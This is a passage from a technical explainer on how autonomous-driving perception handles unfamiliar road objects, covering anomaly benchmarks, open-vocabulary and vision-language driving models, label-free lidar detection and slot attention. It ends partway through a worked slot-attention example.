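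Grouping helped less with varied objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan's F1 score counts whole objects and penalises both misses and false groups. OoDDINO raised RbA's F1 score from 60.9 to 89.9 on the small obstacles of ObstacleTrack, but only from 46.8 to 54.9 on the varied objects of AnomalyTrack, where AP fell from 90.9% to 85.6%.

Tracking can remove alarms that appear only briefly. The software follows each group of flagged pixels from frame to frame, allowing for the car's own movement, and reports it only if it persists. If false alarms were independent between frames, the chance that the same patch of road would trigger one in three consecutive frames would be $0.0211^3$, or about one in 100,000, and the 44,000 false pixels would fall to about 20.

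Real errors are not independent, because a puddle or an oddly patched stretch of asphalt can fool the network in every frame. The actual reduction is therefore probably much smaller. Waiting from the first frame to the third also takes 0.2 seconds at ten frames per second, and a car at 25 metres per second (56 mph) travels five metres in that time.

The benchmarks in the table don't measure this benefit because they score single images or single lidar frames. Zhang and colleagues mention one system, DetSeg, that stabilises detected regions over time, and Yan and Elger point to a newer video dataset that tests for consistency between frames.

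### Small tests and selected objects

RoadAnomaly has only 60 photographs, so a couple of difficult images can change the order of the leading systems. PixOOD has the highest AP on it, 96.39%, but Mu and colleagues list PixOOD at 68.88% AP and 54.33% FPR95 on AnomalyTrack, a later and larger version of the same benchmark. A good result on RoadAnomaly is therefore weak evidence of performance elsewhere.

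Large objects also dominate scores that count pixels. Suppose a test contains one cow that covers 95,000 pixels and 50 bricks of 100 pixels each. A system that finds the cow and misses every brick has caught 95% of the unknown pixels. OoDIS extends two of the benchmarks that *SAFe* (2026) describes by adding labels for individual objects, so researchers can count each object separately.

Researchers also decide what counts as unknown. For DriveOSS, Yan and colleagues placed many of the objects on or beside the road themselves and recorded others they came across while driving. They didn't score fixtures such as benches and bus shelters. A network trained on the 19 categories might well raise alarms over a bench, but those alarms don't count as errors. None of these collections reproduces how often a car meets strange objects, so their scores can't predict how many false alarms a car would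 raise for each real one on the road.

Researchers also set FPR95's 95% threshold using the test labels, which a car doesn't have. When Yan and colleagues instead set the threshold on separate scenes, LIDO's alarms overwrote so many correct predictions that its average overlap for known categories fell from 41% to 23%, which would make a car worse at recognising ordinary things.

### Is the unknown object dangerous?

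A novelty score measures how poorly an object fits the known categories, which has little to do with how dangerous the object is. Mu and colleagues give the example of a traffic cone, which is harmless at the roadside but a hazard in the lane, although it looks the same in both places.

To teach a network this difference, Mu and colleagues cut objects such as bins out of the background of Cityscapes images and pasted them onto the road. This produced over 6,000 training images in which the objects are ordinary and only their position is wrong. The resulting system, LARAD, reached an AP of 94.1% and an FPR95 of 4.0% on RoadAnomaly. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, it reached only 77.8% AP, compared with 93.6% for PixOOD. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's lower score to the very small, isolated objects in that set.

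Even a perfect novelty score would have missed most of Waymo's known failures, because they involved familiar objects. A score for a single frame also doesn't cover unforeseen actions, because a child about to run into the road looks like any other child.

When an alarm does go off, the car has to decide what to do. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm marks a real hazard, $C_{\text{hit}}$ the cost of hitting it and $C_{\text{brake}}$ the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is worthwhile if

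$$p > \frac{C_{\text{brake}}}{C_{\text{brake}} + C_{\text{hit}}}$$

If a collision is 100 times as harmful as needless braking, the car should brake whenever $p$ is above about 1%. Slowing down gently does less harm than an emergency stop, so it makes sense at an even lower probability.

But a novelty score is not $p$. To convert the score into $p$, developers would need to know how often hazards appear on the roads where the car drives and how often the system raises false alarms there. They would also need an estimate of the harm, which depends on what the object is. The benchmarks don't provide this information or establish whether the car should slow down, change lanes, stop or ask a remote operator.

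## Do models pretrained on internet data fill the gaps?

A novelty alarm doesn't indicate what the unknown object is, so the planner can't use it to tell a ball from a brick. Networks pretrained on internet pictures might be able to identify the object, because those pictures include plenty of balls, mattresses and overturned lorries. Some of these networks can name far more things than the 4 to 19 categories in a driving benchmark. But pretrained networks still miss objects, and even when a driving model describes a danger correctly, the path it plans may not reflect the description.

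### Images, captions and recorded driving

| Kind of model | Training material | Source of the right answers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised image networks (DINO, DINOv2) | Images alone | A second view of the same image | A list of numbers for each patch of the image |
| Image-text models (CLIP, open-vocabulary detectors) | Images with captions, plus boxes for many detectors | People who wrote the captions and drew the boxes | A score for how well a region fits a phrase |
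| Vision-language-action models | A pretrained image-and-text model, then driving recordings | Captions, written explanations and human drivers' paths | A description of the scene and a path |

DINO, which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2021, learns by comparing two crops of one photograph. A "student" network processes one crop and a "teacher" network of the same design processes the other. Each network outputs probabilities over a large number of groups that have no names. The student's loss is

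$$-\sum_k p^{\text{teacher}}_k \log p^{\text{student}}_k$$

which is smallest when the two outputs agree. The teacher's parameters are a slow-moving average of the student's, and an extra correction stops both networks from putting every picture in the same group. DINOv2 also hides patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for them.

This training uses no labels, such as captions or categories. Patches on two different balls tend to get similar numbers, but nothing connects those numbers to the word "ball" or to a reason to brake, so engineers usually add labels afterwards. Mu and colleagues started their anomaly detector, LARAD, from DINOv2 and then trained it on labelled street scenes. PixOOD is also built on DINOv2, as Laith Nayal and colleagues note, yet its anomaly results were uneven, so good features don't guarantee reliable alarms.

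CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, as Yan and Elger explain. One network turns the image into a vector and another turns the text into one. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Nobody drew boxes around the objects, but captions are a form of human supervision. If someone captions a photograph "my dog at the beach", the caption teaches the network about dogs and beaches but not about the ball at the dog's feet.

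Vision-language-action models also rely on human supervision, because they start from image-text pretraining and then learn from recorded driving. They take in camera frames $I$, the car's recent movement $e$ and text such as a route instruction $g$. Together these form the context $x = (I, e, g)$. The model first generates a piece of reasoning $c$, then a path $a$:

$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x)$$

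The path can depend on the reasoning, but it can also depend directly on the images and the car's past movement, so the formula doesn't require the model to use the reasoning it generates.

### Finding the ball by name

An open-vocabulary detector finds objects that match phrases chosen after training. To find a ball in the road, a typical one works in four steps:

1. A proposal stage marks regions that may contain an object, including a small one around the ball.
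2. An image network turns that region into a vector $v$.
3. A text network turns each phrase on a list, such as "car", "pedestrian", "traffic cone" and "ball", into a vector $t_q$.
4. The detector measures the cosine similarity between $v$ and each $t_q$ (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) and picks the closest phrase.

CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 and applies softmax. If the region scores 0.29 for "ball", 0.22 for "traffic cone", 0.18 for "pedestrian" and 0.17 for "car", "ball" gets a probability over 99.9%, even when no driving dataset has a label for balls.

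If "ball" is not on the list, the same region gets "traffic cone" with a probability of about 98%. Softmax makes the probabilities of the listed phrases sum to 1, so the list becomes the new closed set. In principle, the low similarity of 0.22 could be used to detect that nothing on the list fits, but a region with a real cone may not score much higher.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, measured this failure in seven open-vocabulary detectors on about 5,000 everyday photographs. They first ran each detector with the full list of 80 categories. Then, for each photograph, they removed every category it contained from the list, so any box the detector drew had to be wrong. When they set the score threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct detections from the first run, between 6% and 22% of all the accepted boxes were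 correct, depending on the detector. Most of these detectors already had a "background" option for regions that match no phrase.

Listing every noun in the dictionary might not fill the gaps. When Miller and colleagues added more and more related nouns to image classifiers' lists, the classifiers became worse both at naming known objects and at rejecting unknown ones. Adding nonsense words as decoys worked better, since an unknown object may match a nonsense word more closely than any real category. With 2,500 nonsense words, one classifier made less than half as many errors on unknown objects, but its accuracy on known ones fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. These 2024 results come from ordinary photographs, and current detectors probably do better.

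Yan and Elger's method can flag an object without naming it. Their software outlines the road, treats any gap inside the outline as a candidate and uses CLIP to compare it with phrases for the 19 Cityscapes categories, plus catch-all phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road". If no category phrase gets a probability above 80%, the gap counts as an anomaly. However, if the network that outlines the road mistakes an object for road, there is no gap to check.

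### Searching for 90 rare things

Small objects are also a problem for pretrained models. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had people examine 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets over eight months and mark 90 rare categories, including balls, wheelchairs and animals. For each category, the researchers then used pretrained models to rank the test images by how well they matched a text description.

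The best model reached a mean average precision of 14.3%, and Grounding DINO, a well-known open-vocabulary detector, reached 5.3%. (Despite its name, Grounding DINO isn't built on the label-free DINO.) Typical mistakes were returning ambulances in a search for medical staff and dirty windscreens in a search for fog.

Resolution probably explains part of this. The median box in the category group that includes balls is smaller than 28 by 28 pixels. Several of the models shrink the whole image to 336 by 336 pixels or less. In a Cityscapes image, which is 2,048 pixels wide, a 28-pixel ball would shrink to less than 5 pixels across. One of these models divides its input into patches 14 pixels wide, so the ball would fill only a small part of one patch. The best model in the test accepts images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

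The scores are poor for a safety system but good enough to help a team find more training examples. If a category appears in 50 of the test images, the best model's top 50 results would include about nine of them on average, while a random selection would probably include none. A person can discard the other 41 in a few minutes. The scores don't show how often a car would miss a ball, because a ball can rank below hundreds of false matches from other scenes and still be easy to spot when it is ten metres ahead.

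### Planners on Waymo's rare scenes

A planner that uses a language model doesn't need a list of phrases, because it can generate a description of whatever is in front of the car. In *WOD-E2E*, Waymo's benchmark of rare scenes, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare such planners with others that use no language. The benchmark has 4,021 recorded segments with animals, debris, flooded roads, people directing traffic and similar problems. To show how rare such scenes are, the team applied its search method to 6.4 million miles of driving. Software selected 0.1% of it, and human reviewers kept about a third of that.

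For each test moment, people rated three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. A planner's path earns the full rating $s$ of a rated path if it stays close enough, and less if it strays:

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d - 1,\ 0)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. The planner's score is the best result among the three rated paths, averaged over checks at three and five seconds, with a minimum of 4.

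| Planner | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Language model | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion (refines random paths into plausible ones) | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Language model | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Language model | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.543 |

Of the three entries built on language models, Poutine came first, but the other two scored below UniPlan, which generates no reasoning. All three use the same pretrained language model, Qwen2.5, so the gap between Poutine and AutoVLA must come from what their developers did after pretraining. Poutine's developers used the benchmark score as the reward in a final round of training. That is legitimate in a competition, but it makes Poutine's lead weaker evidence for the value of internet knowledge.

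Waymo's own baseline gives a more negative result. The company fine-tuned a version of Gemini on the benchmark's training scenes, using images from all eight cameras. Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight network with three cameras and no language model, scored slightly higher. Waymo deliberately kept the baseline simple, combining the images into one low-resolution composite and using no step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison shows only that internet pretraining isn't enough by itself.

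The scoring is also quite lenient. At 11 metres per second or faster, a planner's path can be 4 metres further along the road after three seconds than the best-rated path and lose no points. Those 4 metres could be the difference between stopping before the debris and hitting it. The test replays recordings, so a bad decision never leads to a worse situation. The search for scenes relied heavily on Waymo's existing detection and tracking software, so it may have left out objects that this software missed.

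### When the explanation and the path disagree

Pretraining could help most with cases like the ball and the child. Much internet text links balls with children, and a model could use that link to slow the car before the child appears. This works only if the knowledge affects the path the model plans as well as the explanation it gives.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this independently at KAIST, a South Korean university. They selected scenes in which a model's reasoning called for a move to the left or right, then checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its reasoning in 187 of 202 scenes. The path of Alpamayo-1.5, a model from NVIDIA, matched in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. Some of the mismatches may be due to bends in the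 road, because the test used only the path's end point. A car that nudges left around a parked truck still ends up on the right if the road bends right.

The researchers also edited the reasoning while leaving the camera images unchanged. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and measured how far the path moved, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Such edits moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and a fourth model, ORION, more than changing its meaning did. So although AutoVLA's explanations usually match its turns, they don't seem to cause them.

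*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gives starker examples. Two models correctly reasoned that the light was red and the car needed to wait, but still planned to move when the researchers altered the text inputs, which include the car's past movement. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

A weak link between the explanation and the car's path may be safer when the explanation is wrong, because the path then depends mainly on the cameras. But it also means that an engineer can't rely on the explanation to find out why the car did something, and that a correct warning about a child is useless if it doesn't affect the path.

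The explanations are often poor. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell which things in ordinary nuScenes scenes were affecting the car, which could soon affect it and which were irrelevant. A pedestrian waiting at a crossing, for instance, doesn't affect the car until she steps out. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would score about 46% on this mix of two-option and four-option questions, and four models scored lower.

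Driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models their language components came from. Training on driving data can apparently erase some of the knowledge that made the pretrained model attractive. Chembu and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's answers and the accuracy of its paths, although they tested too few models to detect anything but a strong correlation.

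### Invented objects

A pretrained model can detect objects that aren't there. Miller and colleagues tested this in their second run, where every phrase on the list named something absent from the photograph. The detectors drew about 20 to 300 false boxes per image. Many had low scores, so a strict threshold would remove them, but one strict enough to make 95% of the accepted boxes correct also discarded more than half of the real detections.

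Driving models that write text could make a similar mistake by mentioning an object whether or not the camera images show it. Manalu and colleagues tested for this by erasing the object that a model had given as the reason for its driving decision, along with the object's shadow and reflections. Across 425 objects and three models, the new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present. This is good evidence that the models' descriptions depend on the images, but it doesn't show how often the models invent other things. In some cases, the description also changed while the path stayed almost the same.

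### Ten billion numbers per word

Large models are also slow. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and for each one the computer has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with ten billion parameters, about the size of Alpamayo-1.5, takes up 10 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. If the car's computer reads 250 gigabytes per second, each word takes at least 0.04 seconds, and a 25-word explanation takes at least one second. A car moving at 25 metres per second travels at least 25 metres in that time.

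Engineers can shorten the text, shrink the model, or have a faster planner control the car while the language model runs in parallel. Waymo's hybrid design roughly follows the last approach.

Image-text models are faster because they don't generate text. CLIP can convert its phrases to vectors once, before the drive, so a longer list of phrases adds little work. Grounding DINO has to combine the image and the text again for each frame. Mu and colleagues argue that systems which chain such a detector to an anomaly network are too slow for a car, but they give no timings.

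### Is a big enough vocabulary an open one?

Some engineers hope that broad pretraining will make label-free object discovery unnecessary. They argue that the internet already has pictures of almost anything that might fall off a lorry, so a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures will rarely encounter a truly unknown kind of object. Such a model could also predict that a child may follow a ball and recognise that a plastic bag is harmless, which an "unknown obstacle" box can't convey. Xu and colleagues refer to this promise of "world knowledge", and recent detectors that find most of the unfamiliar objects in everyday photographs give it some support.

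Others think pretraining only enlarges the closed set of things a model can recognize. Miller and colleagues argue this about detectors that depend on a list of phrases. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) also argues that driving in the open world remains a major challenge despite pretrained models.

Measurements so far suggest that models pretrained on internet data greatly narrow the gaps but don't close them. A car with a good open-vocabulary detector has a better chance of recognising a ball than one limited to ten categories. But someone still has to choose the phrases the detector looks for, and the detector still has to propose the region containing the object. Models that generate free text don't need a list of phrases, but their advantage on Waymo's rare scenes is small, and the paths they plan often don't follow from what they write.

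The car doesn't always need to name an object, though. A collapsed stack of scaffolding wrapped in tarpaulin may not match any phrase well, but a large, solid object in the lane is reason enough to brake.

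## Can motion and lidar reveal objects without labels?

Laser points that move together probably belong to one object, whatever kind of object it is. When a sofa slides off a trailer, its points all move in the same direction at about the same speed, while the points on the road stay still.

Researchers use this principle to produce boxes automatically, then train ordinary detectors on them. On vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, the best recent ones score 50–60% as high as detectors trained on human labels. It is much less clear how well they would find a sofa, because the test data have no labels for sofas.

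### Estimating how each point moved

Scene flow is the 3D motion of each point in a scene between two moments. The methods here estimate it by finding the motion that best aligns one lidar sweep with the next. They can't simply track individual points, because the laser hits slightly different spots in every sweep and a point in one has no exact match in the next.

To detect moving objects, the software has to correct for the car's own movement. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its lidar makes ten sweeps per second, a parked van ahead appears one metre closer with each sweep. The software has the car's position at each sweep, so it can convert successive sweeps to the same fixed coordinates. The van's points then line up, and only points from objects that moved are out of place.

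Najibi and colleagues discard the ground and other static points, then split the rest into clusters. For each cluster $C_t$, they fit a small network that gives every point $p$ a movement $f(p)$. Apart from a similar term that checks the motion backwards, the network minimises

$$\sum_{p \in C_t} D\big(p + f(p),\, C_{t+1}\big) + \frac{0.1}{|C_t|} \sum_{i \neq j} \lVert f_i - f_j \rVert^2$$

Here $D$ measures how far the shifted point is from the nearest point in $C_{t+1}$, the part of the next sweep around the cluster. The second sum penalises differences in motion between points in the same cluster, which assumes that they belong to one object. The next sweep replaces human labels, and the software fits the networks from scratch for each pair of sweeps.

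An earlier method fitted one network to the whole scene. It predicted some movement for buildings and too little for pedestrians, perhaps because fitting fast objects interfered with fitting slow ones. The new version cut the average error from 45.5 to 1.7 centimetres, but most points in a street stand still, so this average mainly reflects the background. For points moving at 3 to 6 metres per second, roughly the speed of a cyclist, the predicted and true sets of points overlapped by 47%, up from 15%.

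### From moving points to a trained detector

Najibi and colleagues group the points once by position and once by motion, and keep two points together only if they share a group both times. Two cars passing close to each other move differently, so they get separate boxes. The average motion of a group sets the direction its box faces.

These first boxes cover only the visible part of an object. A tracker moves each box along its estimated flow and matches it with a box in the next sweep. The software then lines up all the points along a track, so a van's rear from one sweep and its side from another form a fuller shape. It fits a box to that shape and copies the box back to every sweep. This step uses sweeps from later in the recording, so it can produce training labels but can't run in this form while the car drives.

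The researchers trained a standard lidar detector on these boxes and tested it on objects moving faster than 1 metre per second in the Waymo Open Dataset. The detector reached an average precision of 42.1 out of 100 (a score that reflects both missed objects and false boxes). The same pipeline scored 9.6 without scene flow and 49.9 with flow from a network trained on human labels, so better motion estimates would still have helped.

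To imitate an unforeseen category, they also hid the human labels for one type of road user. A detector with labels only for pedestrians and cyclists scored 0 on vehicles. Adding automatic boxes for vehicles raised this to 65.4, compared with 97.5 for human labels. When the detector had labels only for vehicles, automatic boxes raised its score on pedestrians and cyclists from 0 to only 20.8, compared with 88.7 for human labels. People on foot move slowly and return few laser points, which probably explains much of the difference.

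Automatic tracks can also train a forecaster. Najibi and colleagues used a network that predicts six possible paths over eight seconds from one second of movement. When trained only on pedestrians and cyclists, it predicted vehicle paths badly, but adding automatic vehicle tracks recovered much of the lost accuracy. The best result came from combining human labels for vehicles with automatic ones for other road users.

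These tests favor the method because a "hidden" vehicle is still one of the most common things on the road. The recordings contain many moving vehicles to learn from, whereas a sofa that slides off a trailer once provides a single track.

### Comparing drives past the same place

A detector trained only on moving objects gets contradictory examples, because a moving car counts as an object while an identical parked car has no box and counts as background. *Learning to Detect Mobile Objects from LiDAR Scans Without Labels* (You, Luo et al., 2022) presents MODEST, which avoids part of this problem by comparing several drives along the same street.

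For a position $q$, MODEST counts the laser points nearby on each drive $t$, written $N_t(q)$, and calculates how evenly they are spread over the $T$ drives:

$$P_t(q) = \frac{N_t(q)}{\sum_{t'} N_{t'}(q)}, \qquad \tau(q) = \frac{-\sum_t P_t(q)\log P_t(q)}{\log T}$$

Suppose there are four drives along the same road. A wall returns about 50 lidar points each time, so its persistence score $\tau$ is close to 1. A van that was there on only one drive scores 0, and a van parked there on two of the four scores 0.5. MODEST draws boxes around groups of points with low scores, unless a box is underground, in the air or far too large. It misses a van parked in the same spot on all four drives, because that van scores close to 1, as the wall does.

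Self-training recovers many of these missed vehicles. A detector trained on the first boxes draws new boxes on the training recordings. The method discards boxes with persistent points and trains a new detector on the rest. Parked cars resemble the moving ones the detector has learned, so it begins to find them too. On a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, average precision rose from 37.9 to 62.7 after 40 rounds. The same detector trained on human labels scored 69.1.

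That gap is small partly because the test was lenient. It counted all road users as one category and required a box to overlap the true one by only 25%. MODEST tends to draw its boxes too small, which would lower its score on a stricter test. On nuScenes, it scored 6.6 after ten rounds, compared with 18.2 with training on human labels. The nuScenes lidar has fewer beams, and the training set was about a third as large.

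Persistence could also reveal stationary debris that flow misses. A mattress that fell into the lane this morning doesn't move while the car approaches, but it wasn't there on earlier drives, so its points get a persistence score of 0. You et al. tested only road users, so whether this works for real debris is an open question. The method also requires earlier recordings of the same stretch of road and accurate positioning.

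A fixed roadside sensor makes the comparison easier because it watches one place continuously. *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026) describes such sensors training their own detectors, then sending their detections to a passing car as training labels. The roadside detectors reached an average precision of 82.8% within their own fields of view. That figure does not apply to the car's detector, which has to work while moving and on streets without roadside sensors.

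### Matching still objects to moving ones

A parked car looks like a moving car in a camera image. *UNION* (Lentsch, Caesar and Gavrila, 2024) groups lidar points from 15 sweeps into candidate objects and marks those that move at 0.5 metres per second or faster. It then uses DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, to describe each candidate's appearance, and sorts the candidates into 20 groups by visual similarity.

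If at least 5% of the candidates in a group are moving, UNION treats the entire group as things that can move. For example, if 80 of 1,000 car-like candidates are moving, UNION also learns from the 920 stationary ones. A group of walls and trees has almost no moving members, so UNION discards it.

On nuScenes, the resulting detector scored 39.5 with all road users in one category, compared with 78.7 for a detector trained on human labels. Grouping by position alone scored 13.8, and adding motion raised this only to 14.2, so nearly all the improvement came from appearance. With separate categories for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, UNION averaged 25.1, while the supervised detector averaged 65.2. UNION scored 0.0 for cyclists, although the nuScenes rules ignore results at very low precision or recall.

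Lentsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard rare objects because of the 5% rule. For example, it might group a lone street-sweeping machine with skips and containers, then discard the whole group.

### Predicting occupied space

A planner can avoid a solid object without having a bounding box for it. In *UnO*, Agro, Sykora and colleagues (2024) at Waabi trained a network that takes past lidar sweeps and predicts whether any given position will be occupied at any moment up to three seconds ahead. Later sweeps supply the correct answers for training. The space between the sensor and each point the laser hit is treated as empty, and the researchers assume that the first 10 centimetres behind the point are occupied.

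A stationary refrigerator blocks the laser just as a moving one does, so the method doesn't need objects to move. The network also learned to fill in the hidden parts of objects, because those parts often came into view later as the car moved.

On nuScenes, the network predicted how far each future laser pulse would travel with an average error of 1.15 metres, compared with 1.71 metres for the best earlier method. Roads and buildings dominate that average, so Agro and colleagues also measured how much of the space inside human-drawn boxes the network marked as occupied, with every method set to the same precision. The network marked more of this space than the earlier method did for almost all categories, including strollers.

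UnO doesn't output separate objects, so it has no detection gap to measure. The nearest comparison comes from training it further on human labels to predict the space vehicles will occupy. With roughly a tenth of the labels, it did better than two supervised networks trained on all of them. This is good evidence that raw lidar can reduce the need for labels, but UnO still needed some labels, and the result covers only vehicles.

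### How much of the gap remains

The scores above are out of date. *OWL* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is among the strongest recent methods on Waymo's data. It scored 44.8 on vehicles, 27.2 on pedestrians and 31.7 on cyclists, while a supervised detector scored 67.3, 68.2 and 67.4. Averaged over the three categories, OWL scored 34.6, compared with 67.6 for the supervised detector and 18.2 for CPD, a method from 2024.

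In *Unified Unsupervised and Sparsely-Supervised 3D Object Detection*, He, Zhao and Chen (2026) report a score of 38.3 on nuScenes for a method called SPL. If Lentsch and colleagues' supervised score of 65.2 is a fair comparison for both methods, SPL closes about a third of the gap between UNION and supervised training. The two teams used the same detector design but may have used different settings.

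| Method | Test | Automatic labels | Human labels | Share of supervised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's method, 2022 | Waymo, vehicles | 65.4 | 97.5 | 67% |
| Waymo's method, 2022 | Waymo, pedestrians and cyclists | 20.8 | 88.7 | 23% |
| MODEST, 2022 | Lyft, one category | 62.7 | 69.1 | 91% |
| MODEST, 2022 | nuScenes, one category | 6.6 | 18.2 | 36% |
| UNION, 2024 | nuScenes, one category | 39.5 | 78.7 | 50% |
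| UNION, 2024 | nuScenes, three categories | 25.1 | 65.2 | 38% |
| OWL, 2025 | Waymo, average of three categories | 34.6 | 67.6 | 51% |
| SPL, 2026 | nuScenes, three categories | 38.3 | 65.2 | 59% |

The rules for what counts as a correct box differ between rows, so MODEST's 91% doesn't show that it is better than OWL. The fairest comparisons are between UNION and SPL on the same three categories, and between OWL and CPD.

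Both recent improvements rely on human knowledge. OWL gives a language model the size, speed and number of lidar points of each automatically generated box and asks whether the box is plausible. In Guo and colleagues' component tests, this check raised the average score by about 11 points, while warm-up training in predicting occupied space added about 4. SPL starts from YOLOv12, an off-the-shelf image detector trained on human-drawn boxes, and projects its detections onto the lidar points. According to He and colleagues, this can't supply labels for barriers or traffic cones.

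Knowledge of ordinary cars and pedestrians helps a detector on a benchmark of those objects, but it may make the detector worse at finding unforeseen ones. OWL deletes a box that fails both the language model's check and a check against typical sizes, and a sliding sofa could easily fail both. A detector can therefore close the gap on the benchmark while losing some of the ability to detect unfamiliar objects that made motion attractive.

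The benchmarks don't penalise this loss. Their labels cover only listed categories, so a correct box around a sofa counts as a false alarm. None of the scores in the table measures how often a label-free detector finds objects that supervised training left out.

*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) suggests a more modest use for methods without 3D labels. Its method checked a supervised lidar detector's results against object outlines from a text-prompted camera model, and average precision on nuScenes rose from 59.6 to 63.0 without further training.

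### Where the groups and boxes go wrong

Distant objects are harder to detect because lidar points spread out. OWL's average score was 57.7 for objects within 30 metres and 13.6 for those beyond 50 metres. On a fast road, a car travelling at 25 metres per second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 57 metres to stop, so it must detect obstacles at the range where OWL does worst. *Unsupervised Multi-agent and Single-agent Perception from Cooperative Views* (2026) argues that cameras add appearance but don't replace the missing points. Its method combines lidar from several vehicles during training to get denser point clouds.

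Small and flat objects can disappear before any grouping starts. UNION keeps only points more than 30 centimetres above the estimated ground. A football is about 22 centimetres across, so UNION would discard a ball rolling in front of the car, even though it is moving. Lowering the cutoff would keep the ball but also let in kerbs and uneven patches of road, which could then be mistaken for objects.

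Flow-based methods still have difficulty detecting objects that never move. Persistence can pick out new debris and UnO can mark it as occupied, but a detector trained on moving objects is not trained to detect a fallen ladder. In the car, this detector is an ordinary network that has learned certain shapes, and it can miss a new one, as a supervised detector can. Engineers could also run the grouping live as a safeguard alongside the detector, but it would lack the later sweeps that complete each object's shape.

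Two people walking side by side are close in both position and motion, so the system can put them in one box. This matters little until one of them turns towards the road. If a child lets go of a parent's hand and runs, the system may not separate them until the child has taken a step or two, and it then needs more lidar sweeps to estimate the child's speed reliably. The system can also split one object into several when its parts move differently, as the cab and trailer of a lorry do when it turns.

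A correct box may still give the planner very little information. Lidar-only methods generally put everything in a single category, as *OpenBox* (2025) points out, because laser points reveal little about what an object is. Simple lidar grouping provides an object's position and size, and motion adds its speed, but the planner still can't distinguish a drifting bag from a rolling stone.

*VESPA* (2025) uses vision-language models to add names to the detected objects. This brings back the weaknesses of models trained on captions, but an object can keep its bounding box even if its name is wrong or missing.

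## How well can a network divide driving video into objects by itself?

Lidar grouping relies on hand-written rules, some of which would delete a rolling ball. A slot model instead learns from data how to divide up a scene, without anyone specifying what counts as an object. It has to rebuild a video from a few vectors, called slots, and if training goes well, each slot ends up representing one object, whatever its kind.

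Slot models divide computer-generated scenes of simple shapes into objects almost perfectly. On real streets, their slots follow many vehicles and pedestrians, but only roughly. Segmentation networks trained with human supervision also divide synthetic scenes more accurately than slot models do.

### Sharing an image among slots

In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020), Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced the method behind most of these models. An image network first turns the picture into feature vectors $h_1, \dots, h_N$, one for each small patch. The model also draws $K$ starting slots at random from a single bell curve, whose centre and width it learned in training. It then compares every patch with every slot:

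$$M_{n,j} = \frac{k(h_n) \cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad a_{n,j} = \frac{e^{M_{n,j}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{n,l}}}$$

Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps that produce vectors of length $D$, and $a_{n,j}$ is slot $j$'s share of patch $n$. The softmax runs across the slots, so the shares of each patch add up to one. If one slot's share of a patch rises, the other slots' combined share must fall, which researchers call competition between slots.

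Each slot then gets the average of the patches, weighted by its shares:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_n a_{n,j}\, v(h_n)}{\sum_n a_{n,j}}$$

where $v$ is another learned map. A small recurrent unit blends $u_j$ with the slot's old value to give the new one. Locatello and colleagues run these steps three times.

Ordinary attention applies the softmax across patches, so every slot could concentrate on the same lorry and leave out a ball beside it. When the softmax is applied across slots, the ball's patches must be assigned to at least one slot. A standard detector, by contrast, is trained to treat unlabelled objects as background.

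Finally, a decoder turns each slot separately into a picture $y_j$ and a mask $m_j$. At every pixel $p$, a second softmax makes the masks add up to one, and the model combines the pictures:

$$\hat{y}(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} m_j(p)\, y_j(p)$$

Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstruction $\hat{y}$ and the original image. This loss has no term for objects. But each slot can hold only a little information and the decoder can't combine information from different slots, so it is usually efficient to store a whole object in one slot.

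### Two slots and three patches

For example, an image might have three patches, each described by two numbers. The first number is high for ball-like patches and the second for road-like ones. The middle of the ball is (2, 0), the ball's edge is (2, 1) because it includes some road, and the road is (0, 2). Slot 1 starts at (1, 0.5) and slot 2 at (0.5, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, this example omits the learned maps and the division by $\sqrt{D}$, and replaces each slot with its weighted average.

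For the ball's edge, the match with slot 1 is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the match with slot 2 is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. The softmax turns these into shares of 0.62 and 0.38. The model does the same for the other patches, then averages all the patches for each slot, using the shares as weights. This moves slot 1 to (1.67, 0.72) and slot 2 to (0.94, 1.34). The slots are now further apart, so the next round divides the patches more sharply.

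| Patch | Slot 1's share, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the ball (2, 0) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Edge of the ball (2, 1) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Road (0, 2) | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

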